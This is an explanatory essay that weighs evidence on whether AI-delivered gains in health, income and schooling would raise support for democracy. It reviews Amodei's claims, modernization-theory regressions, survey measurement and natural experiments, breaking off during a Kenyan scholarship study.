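# Would AI-Delivered Gains in Health and Education Strengthen Support for Democracy?

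## What is the claim, and how is support for democracy measured?

Support for democracy means preferring democratic government to alternatives such as rule by a strong leader, the army or unelected experts. It differs from satisfaction with democracy, which is a person's judgement of how well the system works in their own country. Neither measures how a country is governed, since people can dislike democracy while living in a working one, or want it while living in an autocracy (a country whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections). Social scientists have argued since the 1950s that economic development, with the education and city life it brings, makes countries democratic or keeps them so. This argument is called modernization theory.

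Some hopeful accounts of advanced AI depend on a version of this claim. In these accounts, if AI cures diseases, relieves mental illness, teaches children better and makes poor countries richer, more people will want democracy and fewer will want a strongman.

### Amodei's claim and its conditions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the idea most directly in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Most of the essay describes what AI more capable than Nobel laureates might achieve within five to ten years, such as defeating most diseases, curing most mental illness and perhaps bringing very fast growth to poor countries. Amodei expects the resulting improvements in education, mental health and well-being to "increase democracy", because each is "negatively correlated with support for authoritarian leaders". Amodei's explanation is that people want more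 self-expression once their other needs are met, that democracy is one form of self-expression, and that authoritarianism thrives on fear and resentment.

Amodei attaches conditions to the claim. He says that a better quality of life should promote democracy "all things equal", and that historically it has done so "to at least some extent". He also assumes that a coalition of democracies holds the most powerful AI and uses it to counter autocracies' propaganda and to open channels of information that autocracies cannot block. He expects governments to tilt gradually towards democracy only under those conditions.

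Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei is more pessimistic than the quoted sentence suggests. He calls the link between economic development and democracy "a very loose trend", with frequent backsliding, and cites the failed American hope that trade would liberalize China. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". Better propaganda and surveillance may even help autocrats. The essay therefore doesn't forecast that AI will make the world democratic, but its statement about attitudes is unqualified and testable.

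Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is darker in tone and mainly about risks. Amodei worries that autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI strategic advice "structurally tend to favor autocracies", though some of them have legitimate defensive uses. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, which machines would not do. Democratic governments might also turn these tools on their own citizens. He also worries that ordinary people would lose leverage if AI did most of the work, because democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population.

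None of this challenges the link between well-being and attitudes, which the chapters on power and the economy neither repeat nor withdraw. But it could make those attitudes less useful, because people might come to want democracy more while having less power to get it. The broader hope also remains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that calls for slower AI development but still lists "a renaissance of democracy and freedom" among the things AI could bring.

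For the hope to come true, four things have to happen:

1. AI produces gains in health, well-being, education or income.
2. The gains reach ordinary people, including people in places where support for democracy is weak.
3. Those people come to prefer democracy more than they otherwise would have.
4. Their changed attitudes alter how their country's rulers govern, or who the rulers are.

Amodei is most confident that AI will produce the gains. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth in poor countries, and he names corruption and people's suspicion of new treatments as obstacles to the gains spreading. The correlation with support for authoritarian leaders concerns only attitudes, so the phrase "increase democracy" goes beyond it by making a claim about how states behave.

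The effects at each link multiply, so modest effects along the chain produce a small one at the end. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI tutoring gives half of a population the equivalent of two extra years of school, and each year raises support for democracy by 0.05 of a standard deviation (SD, the typical spread of answers in a survey). Average support then rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.05 SD. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would raise the share of people who prefer democracy from 64%, for example, to about 66%. If public opinion doesn't influence the government, this increase won't change how the country is run.

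### Why a correlation is not enough

Educated people do tend to express more support for democracy. It does not follow that education put the support there.

People who stay on at school can be more likely to prefer democracy even if school has no effect on their views. In another example with invented numbers, 100 of 200 children grow up in homes where the family argues about politics over dinner. Of these 100, 80 stay on at school, and 80% prefer democracy as adults whether they stay on or not. Of the 100 children from other homes, 20 stay on, and 50% prefer democracy either way. A survey of all 200 as adults would find that 74% of those who stayed on prefer democracy, compared with 56% of those who left early, though school caused none of this 18-point gap. Österman and Robinson (2022), in *Educating Democrats or Autocrats?*, describe a body of research that treats education as a stand-in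 for family background and personality.

Causation can also run the other way, from attitudes to schooling. A fifteen-year-old who already enjoys debate and resents being told what to think may stay on at school for that reason.

Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin toss determines which children receive a scholarship, the argumentative families and the debate-loving teenagers end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Any later difference in attitudes comes from the scholarship or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. But few governments will assign education at random, and experiments of this kind tend to be small and local and to follow people for a few years, while the claim about AI concerns whole societies over a generation.

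Natural experiments use events that divide people into groups almost at random but were not arranged for research. Österman and Robinson use 17 reforms in 13 European countries, introduced between 1947 and 1991, that lengthened compulsory schooling by at least a year for children born on or after a certain date. People born just before and just after the cut-off grew up in much the same country with similar parents, and their group did not depend on their opinions. Researchers can then divide the gap in attitudes by the gap in schooling. For example, if the younger group averages 0.4 more years of school and 0.02 SD more support, the estimate is 0.05 SD for each year.

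The estimate describes only those whom the law kept in school, because a reform changes nothing for children who would have stayed on anyway. Reforms also tended to change several things at once. When Hungary raised compulsory schooling from eight years to ten in 1960, it set up "continuation schools" that concentrated on farm and factory work, so a study of that reform cannot easily separate the effect of more schooling from that of a different kind of schooling. For a similar reason, Österman and Robinson leave out reforms that coincided with a change of regime, such as those right after the fall of communism.

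Nobody can assign incomes or school systems to whole countries at random, so country-level research leans on country fixed effects, a statistical control that compares each country only with itself over time. In a typical equation,

democracy(i, t) = b × income(i, t−1) + c(i) + d(t) + error,

where i is the country and t the year. The term c(i) absorbs everything lasting about a country, such as its geography or colonial past. The term d(t) absorbs whatever hit all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. What remains for b is a narrower matter: after a country has grown richer than its own average, does it become more democratic than its own average? This removes the objection that Norway and Egypt differ in a thousand ways besides income. It does not remove changes inside a country that move both sides together, such as a war that ruins the economy and brings down the government.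 It also discards the long-standing differences between countries, and if prosperity works on politics over a century, those differences may be where the effect is.

### What surveys ask

Interviewers measure support in principle by asking whether people prefer democracy to any other form of government, or whether they consider it a good system. Mattes, Peeraullee and Visser (2026), in *Democracy*, report answers for Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public attitudes across Africa. They combine the preference for democracy with three questions about whether people reject one-person, one-party and military rule. Only people who prefer democracy and reject all three alternatives count as having a full "demand for democracy".

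Pew Research Center (2026) measures satisfaction with a separate question, which asks people how satisfied they are with the way democracy is working in their country and offers four answers, from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied". *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (Schulman and Wike, 2026) reports the results for 16 high-income countries.

Questions about strong leaders come closest to Amodei's phrase "support for authoritarian leaders", but their wording varies widely. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, has asked about "a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament or elections", as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Faith In Democracy on the Decline*. The World Values Survey, which has polled people in dozens of countries since the 1980s, uses almost the same words. Pew Research Center (2024) asked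 about a leader who decides without interference from parliament or the courts. In a five-country European poll, covered in Evangelical Focus' *Two-thirds in Greece, France and Romania, dissatisfied with how democracy works* (2026), respondents imagined a capable leader and said whether they agreed that "I would not mind if they limited democratic rights". The AmericasBarometer, a survey of the Americas, uses the phrase "a strong leader in the government, even if the leader bends the rules". Bending rules is much milder than abolishing elections, so it is a mistake to compare figures from different questions as if they measured the same attitude.

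The answers also depend on who is in power. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) compares US answers to the AmericasBarometer item in two surveys under President Biden and one under President Trump. Under Biden, support for rule-bending leaders rose slightly among Democrats and fell among Republicans, and by 2023 it was higher among Democrats. Republican support rose after Trump's return. Environics Institute's *Public support for autocratic leaders in Canada and the USA* shows that supporters of the governing side were also more favourable to such leaders in both countries in 2025, though the difference was much smaller in Canada. The item therefore partly measures how respondents feel about the leader they have in mind.

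A deeper difficulty is that people mean different things by "democracy." The World Values Survey asks how essential various things are to democracy, including free elections and civil rights but also obedience to rulers and an army that takes over when the government is incompetent. Someone who thinks democracy is mainly about obeying rulers can sincerely say they want democracy. The African figures suggest that loose support is common. Mattes and colleagues find that 64% of people prefer democracy, but only 36% also reject all three authoritarian alternatives. The 28% who prefer democracy without rejecting all three make up more than four in ten of those who prefer it.

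Support for elections can also exceed support for "democracy". Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (2026) puts support for choosing leaders through regular, open and honest elections at 74%, ten points above the preference for "democracy". In Latin America, approval of both democracy and strongmen has been rising, according to AS/COA's *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America*. Some support is conditional. Capital Ethiopia (2026) reported an older Afrobarometer result that 53% of people across 39 countries would accept a military takeover if elected leaders "abuse power for their own ends". In autocracies, people may also hide their true views to stay safe.

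### Where support stands now

| What people said | Where and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer democracy to any other system | 38 African countries, 2024/2025 | 64% | Mattes and colleagues |
| Prefer it and reject one-person, one-party and military rule | 38 African countries, 2024/2025 | 36% | Mattes and colleagues |
| Satisfied with how democracy works | 38 African countries, 2024/2025 | 38% | Mattes and colleagues |
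| Satisfied with how democracy works | 16 high-income countries, spring 2026 | 45% (median) | Schulman and Wike |
| A strong leader who bends the rules is good | Canada and the United States, 2025 | About a third in each | Environics Institute |
| Would not mind an effective leader limiting democratic rights | Five European countries, published February 2026 | 26% | Evangelical Focus |

Over the past decade, full demand for democracy in Africa fell by 10 points on average and by 37 points in Gabon, while opposition to military rule fell by 11 points. Mattes and colleagues link the decline in demand mainly to worsening opinions of government performance. Demand also varies widely between countries, with 64% of Zambians expressing full demand compared with 8% of Malians.

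People often support democracy but are dissatisfied with how it works. In *Democracy's appeal is slipping*, Riccardi reported on an earlier Pew survey of 24 democracies in which a median of 77% called democracy a good system, while 59% were dissatisfied with how it worked in their own country. Afrobarometer's *Democracy on shaky ground in South Africa* reports that about half of South Africans prefer democracy, a share that has been recovering since 2021, but that discontent with how it functions is widespread.

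Satisfaction is also the more volatile of the two. In South Korea it rose from 28% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, after the impeachment of President Yoon Suk Yeol and an early election that the opposition won. In Japan it rose from 24% to 44% after a change of prime minister, and in Australia it fell from 61% to 51% as people's views of the economy worsened. Schooling and health don't change that fast. Better schools or medicine might take a generation to affect political attitudes, and their effect would be very hard to detect in a series that can jump 33 points in a year.

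## Do countries become more democratic as they grow richer and better educated?

Seymour Martin Lipset, an American sociologist, set out the classic version of modernization theory in 1959. He sorted countries in Europe, the English-speaking world and Latin America into more and less democratic groups, and found that the more democratic countries were on average richer, more industrialized, more urban and better educated. Lipset thought these four traits were "so closely interrelated as to form one common factor", and that democracy tended to come with it. Because he claimed only a tendency, a poor democracy such as India does not refute him.

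The correlation between income per person and democracy has lasted. Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, measured it for most years since 1850. Up to 1972 it ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. After 1973 it became erratic and in some years vanished, mainly because some oil exporters had grown rich without becoming democratic. Excluding the big oil and gas producers, it stays between 0.40 and 0.68.

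There are several explanations for why development might lead to democracy. Factory work brings former peasants together in towns, where they can organize. A growing middle class wants political rights to protect its property. Schools teach people to communicate, negotiate and run groups, and office work rewards independent judgement, which is supposed to spread self-expression values (a priority on personal freedom, tolerance and a say in decisions). Lipset added that a rich elite has less to fear from the poor, because some redistribution would hardly hurt it. Treisman doubts this, because a rich elite could lose everything and because autocracies have seized and redistributed land more often than democracies have. Of these explanations, only the spread of new values requires people's preferences to change. Better-organized citizens, for example, may simply become more able to get what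 they already wanted.

### Creating democracies or keeping them alive

In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi pointed out that two different processes could produce Lipset's correlation. Development might make autocracies more likely to become democracies. Or autocracies might fall for reasons unrelated to income, and development might then make the new democracies more likely to survive. The argument hit the field "like a bolt of lightning", according to Boix and Stokes, who disputed it in 2003.

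Wealth and democracy could be linked solely because democracies last longer in rich countries. In an invented example, 2% of autocracies become democracies each year, whatever their income, while 4% of poor democracies and 0.2% of rich ones collapse. In the long run, the share of countries that are democratic settles at the rate at which autocracies become democracies divided by the sum of that rate and the collapse rate. That gives 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%, among poor countries and 2 / (2 + 0.2), or 91%, among rich ones. A researcher comparing countries at one moment would see a very strong link between wealth and democracy, even though wealth had not made autocracies any more likely to become democracies.

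Przeworski and colleagues concluded in a 2000 book that higher income strongly protected democracies from collapse, but they could find no level of development at which autocracies predictably became democracies. If they were right, a sudden rise in living standards would help poor democracies survive but would not make autocracies more likely to democratize.

Their data began in 1950, when most of the countries that industrialized first were already democracies. The autocracies left in the sample were therefore largely countries that had developed without yet becoming democratic, or had developed too little to test the effect. Boix and Stokes extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century, which added western Europe's transitions to democracy. In this longer record, development predicted both whether countries became democracies and whether they remained so.

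In Treisman's more recent estimates, a democracy's chance of still being democratic 20 years later rises from about zero at an income of $2,000 per person to near certainty at $10,000. The direction of this relationship is more trustworthy than its size, because the estimates come from a linear model with 123 observations. The model implies that a tenfold rise in income increases the probability of survival by 1.4, but a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

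### Comparing each country with itself

The most influential challenge to Lipset is *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2004; final version 2008), which tests his claim with country fixed effects. It adds one term, a × democracy(i, t−1), to the equation in the previous section, because a country's level of democracy tends to persist. Income is in logarithms, so its coefficient, b, gives the effect of a proportional rise in income rather than of an extra dollar.

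Their main measure of democracy is Freedom House's index of political rights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The analysts who compile it use a checklist to judge whether elections are free and fair, whether the winners really govern and whether the opposition has any power. Polity, the other index that most of these studies use, rates competition for office and limits on the ruler. Neither index measures what citizens want. The dispute is therefore about regimes rather than attitudes, and prosperity could change either one without the other.

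Acemoglu and colleagues first left out the fixed effects, c(i), as earlier researchers had done, and so compared rich countries with poor ones. With data for every fifth year from 1960 to 2000, b was 0.072. At that value, a doubling of income is associated with a rise in the democracy score of 0.05 after five years and about 0.17 in the long run, because a carries part of each rise into later periods. Even the long-run rise is modest compared with the gap between the United States and Colombia, which was 0.5 at the time. When they added the fixed effects, b fell to 0.010.

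| Data and method | b without country fixed effects | b with country fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| 150 countries, 1960–2000 | 0.072 (0.010) | 0.010 (0.035) |
| Past democracy left out of the equation | 0.233 (0.013) | 0.054 (0.046) |
| The same, with past savings as an instrument | | −0.035 (0.094) |
| The same, with trading partners' income as an instrument | | −0.213 (0.150) |
| 25 countries, 1875–2000, Polity index | 0.116 (0.034) | −0.020 (0.093) |

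The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For the main result, that range is −0.06 to 0.08, which just includes the original 0.072, so this estimate alone cannot show that the effect is smaller than the simple comparison suggested. The evidence for a smaller effect is much stronger when the equation leaves out past democracy, because the top of the range is then about 0.15, well below 0.233. That fixed-effects estimate rules out an effect as large as the raw correlation, but it doesn't establish that the effect is zero.

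Some changes inside a country affect both its income and its democracy. To isolate the effect of income, Acemoglu and colleagues needed an instrument, something that shifts a country's income but doesn't otherwise influence its politics. They tried the savings rate from some years earlier, because countries that save more tend to be richer later. They also tried the income of a country's trading partners, because a boom in Germany raises incomes in the countries that sell to Germany. Both predicted income well, but they found no evidence with either one that higher income produces democracy.

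They admit that neither instrument is perfect. People may save differently when they expect the regime to change, and democratic trading partners may make a country more democratic as well as richer. When they added the partners' own democracy scores to the equation, the scores had no effect. But the estimates are imprecise, as the table shows.

If income doesn't make countries democratic, something else must explain why rich countries are democracies. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the pattern back 500 years, to a time when nearly all societies were undemocratic and differences in income were small. Since then, countries that grew more have also become more democratic. They argue that certain turning points, such as colonization, set countries on paths that led to both growth and democracy or to neither. Settlers in the north-eastern United States became small farmers, which suited representative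 government and allowed new industries to develop. In Peru and Bolivia, the colonizers built great estates on forced labour, and these societies neither grew nor became democratic for a long time.

The paper tests this by adding historical facts to the 500-year comparison, including religion, the date of independence and the limits on rulers at that date. The coefficient on income falls from 0.134 to 0.047. At that rate, by its calculation, an average dictatorship of the year 1500 would need an income of $984 billion per person to become a full democracy. Among former colonies, also adding population density before the Europeans arrived makes the coefficient too small to distinguish from zero.

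On this view, a country that suddenly became richer would keep roughly the regime its history had produced, at least for several decades. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open the possibility that income affects democracy over a century or more. Their method could also miss a worldwide effect. If a technology made the whole world richer at once and the whole world became somewhat more democratic as a result, the effect would appear in d(t), the term for changes common to all countries, and not in b. They infer from the small b that rising incomes did not drive the worldwide spread of democracy. This is reasonable, but it assumes that income differences between countries affect democracy in the same way as a rise in income shared by all of them.

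### The same test for education

Countries that expanded schooling faster than others also did not democratize faster, contrary to what modernization theory predicts. *From Education to Democracy?*, a 2005 companion paper by the same four economists, argued that the link between schooling and democracy disappears with country and year fixed effects. *Income and Democracy* also adds the average years of schooling of people aged 25 and over to its analysis, and finds a negative coefficient that cannot be statistically distinguished from zero.

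Later studies have found that education does have an effect. Fabrice Murtin and Romain Wacziarg estimated in 2014 that the spread of primary education accounts for half of the world's increase in democracy between 1870 and 2000, according to Treisman. Amparo Castelló-Climent found in 2008 that education matters when it is spread evenly across the population. These findings and the earlier null result could both be right if the arrival of mass literacy changes politics but further years of school for people who can already read do much less. In that case, better teaching would have its largest political effect in countries where many children still don't learn to read. But the country-level data are too coarse to confirm this, and some cases don't fit. In the Soviet Union, for example, education rates rose sharply under Leonid Brezhnev, but no democratization followed until after he was gone.

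### Longer records and a capped scale

Critics of Acemoglu and colleagues have mostly accepted the fixed effects and disputed other choices. In a 2011 paper, Carles Boix extended the data back to the nineteenth century and found that income does predict democratization within countries. Treisman reports that Boix got similar results with four different instruments, and that past income helped predict later democratization, but past democracy did not help predict later income. Acemoglu and colleagues had also looked at a longer period, but only at the 25 countries with complete records.

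Boix also argued that the effect is stronger when a democratic power dominates the international order. This resembles Amodei's condition that a coalition of democracies should hold the most powerful AI. The historical support for Boix's claim is less clear, because Treisman found no sign that income has mattered less since 1945 than before.

Jess Benhabib and colleagues raised a different problem in the same year, which is that democracy scores have a maximum. Spain reached it in the early 1980s and has grown much richer since, but its score could not rise any further. In a regression, those decades of growth count as evidence against the theory that countries become more democratic as they grow richer, and so does growth in every other country already at the maximum. About 18% of countries in the twentieth century had perfect scores on the Polity index. When Benhabib and colleagues corrected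 for the maximum, the estimated effect of income became larger and statistically significant.

The result also depends on the choice of estimator. Heid, Langer and Larch (2011), in *Income and democracy*, found a significant positive relation in up to 150 countries in the postwar period, for which Acemoglu and colleagues had found none. Heid and colleagues used system GMM, which copes better with variables that change slowly, as income and democracy both do. It does this by assuming that a country's recent growth is unrelated to its lasting tendency towards democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues had rejected this assumption because the lasting features that make a country democratic may well make it grow faster too. No statistical test settles whether they were right, so a reader's view of the postwar evidence depends a good deal on whether they find the assumption believable.

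An average effect near zero can also hide large differences between countries. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues repeated the original analysis in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, but let the effect vary between groups of countries. They found significant effects of income that differed between former colonies and other countries. Among former colonies, the effects also varied with colonial history and early institutions. If they are right, the same rise in living standards could have different political results in, for example, Ghana and Belarus, and a single coefficient for all countries would not predict the result in either.

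The historical explanation has its own weaknesses. Treisman calculates that a country's colonial history and the origin of its legal system predict less than a fifth of today's variation in regimes. Death rates among early European settlers, which Acemoglu and his co-authors treat as a key cause of good or bad institutions, explain less than a tenth of the variation among former colonies. Panama and Indonesia, for example, had high settler death rates but have been democracies for decades. A turning point 500 years ago also cannot easily explain why a country changed its regime in 1998.

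### Waiting for the leader to go

*Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) examines the timing of these changes. Income per person in Spain quadrupled under Francisco Franco, who ruled from 1939 to 1975, but the regime remained a dictatorship. In 1974, Spain would have looked like a clear counterexample to modernization theory, yet within a few years of Franco's death it was near the top of the democracy ratings.

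Treisman used the same equation as Acemoglu and colleagues but changed the interval between observations from one year to 5, 10, 15 and 20. He also extended the data back to 1820 and restricted the sample to countries that were not yet democracies, which removes the ceiling problem. The total effect of income was 0.03 and indistinguishable from zero with yearly data, 0.18 at ten years, and 0.25 at 20 years. An effect of 0.25 means that an autocracy with an income of $20,000 per person would eventually score 0.58 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than it would with $2,000. The effect appears only with both the longer history and the restriction to autocracies. For all countries between 1960 and 2000, Treisman, like Acemoglu and colleagues, found no effect, even at 20 years.

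In the later review, Treisman repeated the exercise with five definitions of democracy. An autocracy with an income of $10,000 per person is 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to adopt at least minimally competitive elections within two decades. For a transition to liberal democracy, which also requires the rule of law and protection of rights, the difference is only 23 points and falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Prosperity seems to promote contested elections more than it promotes liberal democracy, which is what optimists usually have in mind.

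In the intervening years, a ruler usually leaves. In the ten-year data, the total effect of income is 0.17 if the leader left office during the previous period and close to zero if he stayed. This comparison could be misleading, because the pressures that remove a dictator may also bring in democracy. Treisman therefore looked at rulers who died in office of natural causes, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. In the decade after such a death, countries with an income of $10,000 gained 0.19 more on the democracy scale than countries with $1,000, while income made no difference in decades when no leader left.

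Similarly, recessions and lost wars lead to democracy in richer autocracies only if they bring down the leader. Treisman also lists 21 dictators under whom income per person rose above $6,000, in 1990 prices. In 16 cases, the country liberalized in the decade after the dictator left, often dramatically. Libya and Saudi Arabia are among the exceptions.

Treisman's explanation is that, as a country develops, some of the dictators who come to power are willing to permit reform. They tend either to democratize or to lose office quickly, so those who last are mostly determined opponents of reform. Individual dictators also reform less after their first year. A society can therefore grow richer and better educated for decades under a long-serving ruler, with no visible political effect until that ruler leaves office.

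Schooling seems to work the same way. Treisman finds no significant effect of average years of schooling on democracy when the leader does not change. After a leader leaves, each extra year of schooling is associated with a long-run gain in democracy of about 0.07, though this estimate is based on 65 countries and is only weakly significant. This pattern suggests that the null result for education came partly from averaging over long periods without a change of leader, when democracy could not have changed.

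Fast growth has the opposite effect in the short run, because it helps rulers stay in power by giving them money to spend and making the public more content. Income per person in Indonesia tripled under Suharto, and in 1996 his position looked as secure as ever. Then the Asian financial crisis struck, and protesters forced him out in 1998. By then Indonesia was rich enough for democracy to follow.

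If Treisman is right, a sudden improvement in living standards would first strengthen whoever was in office, including autocrats. Any democratic benefit would come later and in bursts, as leaders died or lost power in countries that had become richer. Better medicine would delay this a little by keeping elderly dictators alive longer.

### The start of growth, and a U-shape

*Income, Democracy, and Growth* (Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde 2025) is one of two 2025 papers that try to explain why researchers have reached such different answers. It argues that researchers should look at when a country's sustained growth began rather than at its level of income. In the paper's model, democratization becomes more likely once a country leaves economic stagnation and begins to grow steadily. People then accumulate skills and other productive resources faster, which reduces the conflict of interest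 between the elite and everyone else and gives the elite less reason to resist democracy. Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde reanalyzed several influential studies, adding the date at which each country's sustained growth began, and the results fit their model.

This need not contradict Treisman's finding that growth protects dictators. A few good years can keep a ruler in office while the skills people acquire in that time weaken the elite's reasons for resisting his successor's reforms. On this account, countries that began to grow steadily long ago would get little further push towards democracy from becoming richer. Countries that have never had sustained growth would gain the most from it, but a single jump in living standards followed by stagnation would not count as sustained growth. The mechanism also depends on ordinary people's skills becoming more valuable, which might not happen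 if machines drive the growth.

*Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which political rights first fall and then rise as a country grows richer. People in the model value political rights for their own sake and divide their time between paid work and political activism, while an elite tries to limit those rights. When wages rise in a poor country, an hour of protest costs more in lost pay, which people badly need, so they work more and protest less, and the elite takes advantage. In a rich country an extra dollar matters less, so higher wages leave people willing to give up some work for politics. This U-shaped pattern would explain why Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of income on democracy, since a straight line drawn through a U can look flat.

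The test of the model covered 151 countries between 1960 and 2010, with country fixed effects and the Polity index rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Below an income of $40,000 per person in 2017 prices, each additional $1,000 lowered the score five years later by 0.83 points. Above $40,000, each additional $1,000 raised it by 0.10 points.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact shape of the curve. The paper sets the turning point at $40,000 after comparing how well several alternatives fit the data. With a turning point of $35,000, neither slope is significant, and a fitted smooth curve turns at around $140,000 to $150,000, an income that almost no country has reached. With a different democracy index, V-Dem, the paper's preferred method gives significant results for turning points of $50,000 and $70,000 but not $40,000. The paper also reports that the curve remains when oil producers are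 excluded, but those versions fail a standard test of whether the instruments are valid.

The decline is almost nine times as steep as the recovery, so a country that became less democratic as its income rose to $40,000 per person would need roughly another $350,000 per person to return to its original level of democracy. This pattern is hard to reconcile with South Korea and Taiwan, which were already liberalizing in the 1980s at incomes far below the supposed turning point.

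Other research also supports the downward half of the U. Debowicz and colleagues cite several studies in which bad economic shocks opened the way to democracy, including one by Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon (2016) on sub-Saharan Africa, where such shocks set off riots and frightened elites into concessions. If hardship sometimes forces governments to make concessions, a rapid rise in wages in a poor autocracy could help its rulers delay them, as Treisman's work on growth would also predict. But in the model, this effect comes from higher pay, which draws people away from politics. Free medical treatment or cheaper goods would not change the wages people lose by protesting, and by the model's logic might even give them more time to protest.

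To check the mechanism, Debowicz and colleagues used World Values Survey data from 103 countries between 1981 and 2022. People's average interest in politics fell as incomes grew in poorer countries and rose as incomes grew in richer ones. Attendance at peaceful demonstrations followed a similar pattern. They warn that causation may run the other way, because people in freer countries have less to fear from taking part. These survey answers are the closest this line of research comes to measuring attitudes, but they don't directly measure support for democracy. Someone who loses interest in politics can still prefer elections to a strongman, and peaceful demonstrators may be marching in support of a strongman.

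## Does more schooling make a person more supportive of democracy?

In surveys around the world, people with more education tend to express more support for democracy. These surveys are better evidence of whether school changes what people want than scores for elections and political rights, which don't measure individual attitudes. Österman and Robinson cite studies that found the same pattern in Malawi and in Russia just after the fall of communism. Researchers disagree about how much the pattern depends on the type of regime. In 2015, Chong and Gradstein found it in both democracies and autocracies, but in 2020, Diwan and Vartanova found it was much stronger in democracies.

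School might produce this pattern directly, by teaching people to follow arguments and political news, or by teaching democratic norms. On the proxy explanation, school does neither, and people with qualifications were already inclined towards democracy by their family or personality. Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, describes another possibility, which sociologists call sorting. Qualifications lead to better-paid, more secure jobs and better-connected friends, and these may change a person's outlook even if the lessons did not.

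### Seventeen European reforms

Österman and Robinson studied European schooling reforms using surveys that asked about support for democracy separately from satisfaction with it, which makes theirs an unusually direct test. For each reform, they compared people born in the last seven years before the longer schooling applied with people from seven birth years that received it. They left out the first affected birth year because school years and calendar years don't line up, so the law reached only some of the children born then. Schooling was lengthening and attitudes were shifting anyway, so they fitted a separate trend across birth years for each reform and tested for a jump at the cut-off.

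The reforms kept people in school about 0.6 years longer on average, less than the laws required. Democracies carried out thirteen of the reforms, and the other four took place in communist Hungary and Poland and in Portugal and Spain under their dictatorships. All the interviews were held between 1995 and 2009, when every country in the sample was a democracy. Some people answered long after leaving school; the first Britons affected by the 1947 reform, for example, were in their sixties or seventies by then.

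Support in principle combines the answers to two questions: whether democracy, despite its problems, is better than any other form of government, and whether a democratic system is a good way to govern the country. Österman and Robinson use "functional" support to mean the answers to three more questions, on whether democracies are indecisive, bad at keeping order or bad for the economy. The last question is how satisfied people are with the way democracy is developing in their country. All the scales run from 1 to 4, and the table gives standard errors in brackets.

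| Outcome | Effect of reforms by democracies | Effect of reforms by autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Support in principle | 0.002 (0.025) | −0.005 (about 0.044) |
| Functional support | −0.004 (0.030) | −0.022 (about 0.039) |
| Satisfaction with democracy | 0.081 (0.033) | −0.104 (about 0.062) |

The standard errors in the last column are approximate, because the paper gives exact ones only for the difference between the two kinds of reform.

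Longer schooling had no visible effect on support for democracy in principle under either kind of regime, but it did affect satisfaction with democracy. Among people who got their extra schooling from a democracy, satisfaction rose by 0.081, equivalent to about eight people in every hundred moving up one step, for example from "not very" to "fairly" satisfied. Among those who got it from a dictatorship, satisfaction fell by slightly more. That fall by itself could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.02. The difference between the two kinds of reform is less likely to be chance, at 0.186 with a standard error of 0.070.

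The contrast doesn't seem to arise just because former dictatorships are worse governed and educated people are better at noticing. It was about the same size when Österman and Robinson looked only at the four countries with an authoritarian past, and similar in Portugal and Spain alone, which each lengthened schooling once under dictatorship and again as a democracy. If schooling made people better at noticing bad government, we would also expect it to make them more interested in politics, but schooling under dictatorship didn't. It did lower their trust in institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts. The lessons taught under dictatorship may have left a lasting distrust of the institutions that came later, but the study can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the extra time in school.

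### How much the null result rules out

For reforms by democracies, the 95% confidence interval for support in principle is 0.002 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or −0.047 to 0.051. Moving more than about five people in a hundred up one step would be an effect outside this interval. Dividing by the 0.6 years of extra school gives roughly −0.08 to 0.09 points per year. Österman and Robinson avoid this conversion, which is only a guide because it assumes that the reforms worked entirely through time in school.

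If people with sixteen years of school score a full point higher on this scale than people with eight, the gap is 0.125 points for each year, and the study rules out that school causes all of it. A gap of 0.4 points would be 0.05 for each year, which is well inside the range, so school could cause all of a moderate gap. The range for schooling under autocracies is wider still, at about −0.09 to 0.08 for each reform.

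Österman and Robinson found no sign that longer compulsory schooling raises support for democracy. They can rule out a large effect but cannot tell a small effect from none, so their conclusion that "we should not expect education to cause support for democratic principles" is stronger than their results support. Elsewhere they are more cautious, and point out that 0.6 years of school is little compared with, for example, the difference between finishing secondary school and finishing university.

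### A scholarship for girls in Kenya

One experiment assigned an educational opportunity at random. In 2001 ICS, a Dutch non-profit, announced a scholarship competition in 34 randomly chosen primary schools in Busia, a poor rural district in western Kenya, with 35 other schools as a comparison group. Girls in grade 6 whose exam marks were in the top 15% won about $19 a year for two years, when Kenya's income per person was about $400 a year. ICS ran the competition again in 2002. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) reports on interviews with 1,387 of the girls four to five years later, when they were 17 to 21.

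The girls from the scholarship schools were still ahead by 0.21 SD on tests of language, arithmetic and reasoning. They were also 8.7 percentage points more likely to have attended secondary school, from a base of 30%. Even girls with very little chance of winning a scholarship had learned more, probably because teachers turned up more often and whole classes worked harder. The main changes in attitudes appeared among these girls too, so the money and prestige of winning don't seem to explain those changes.

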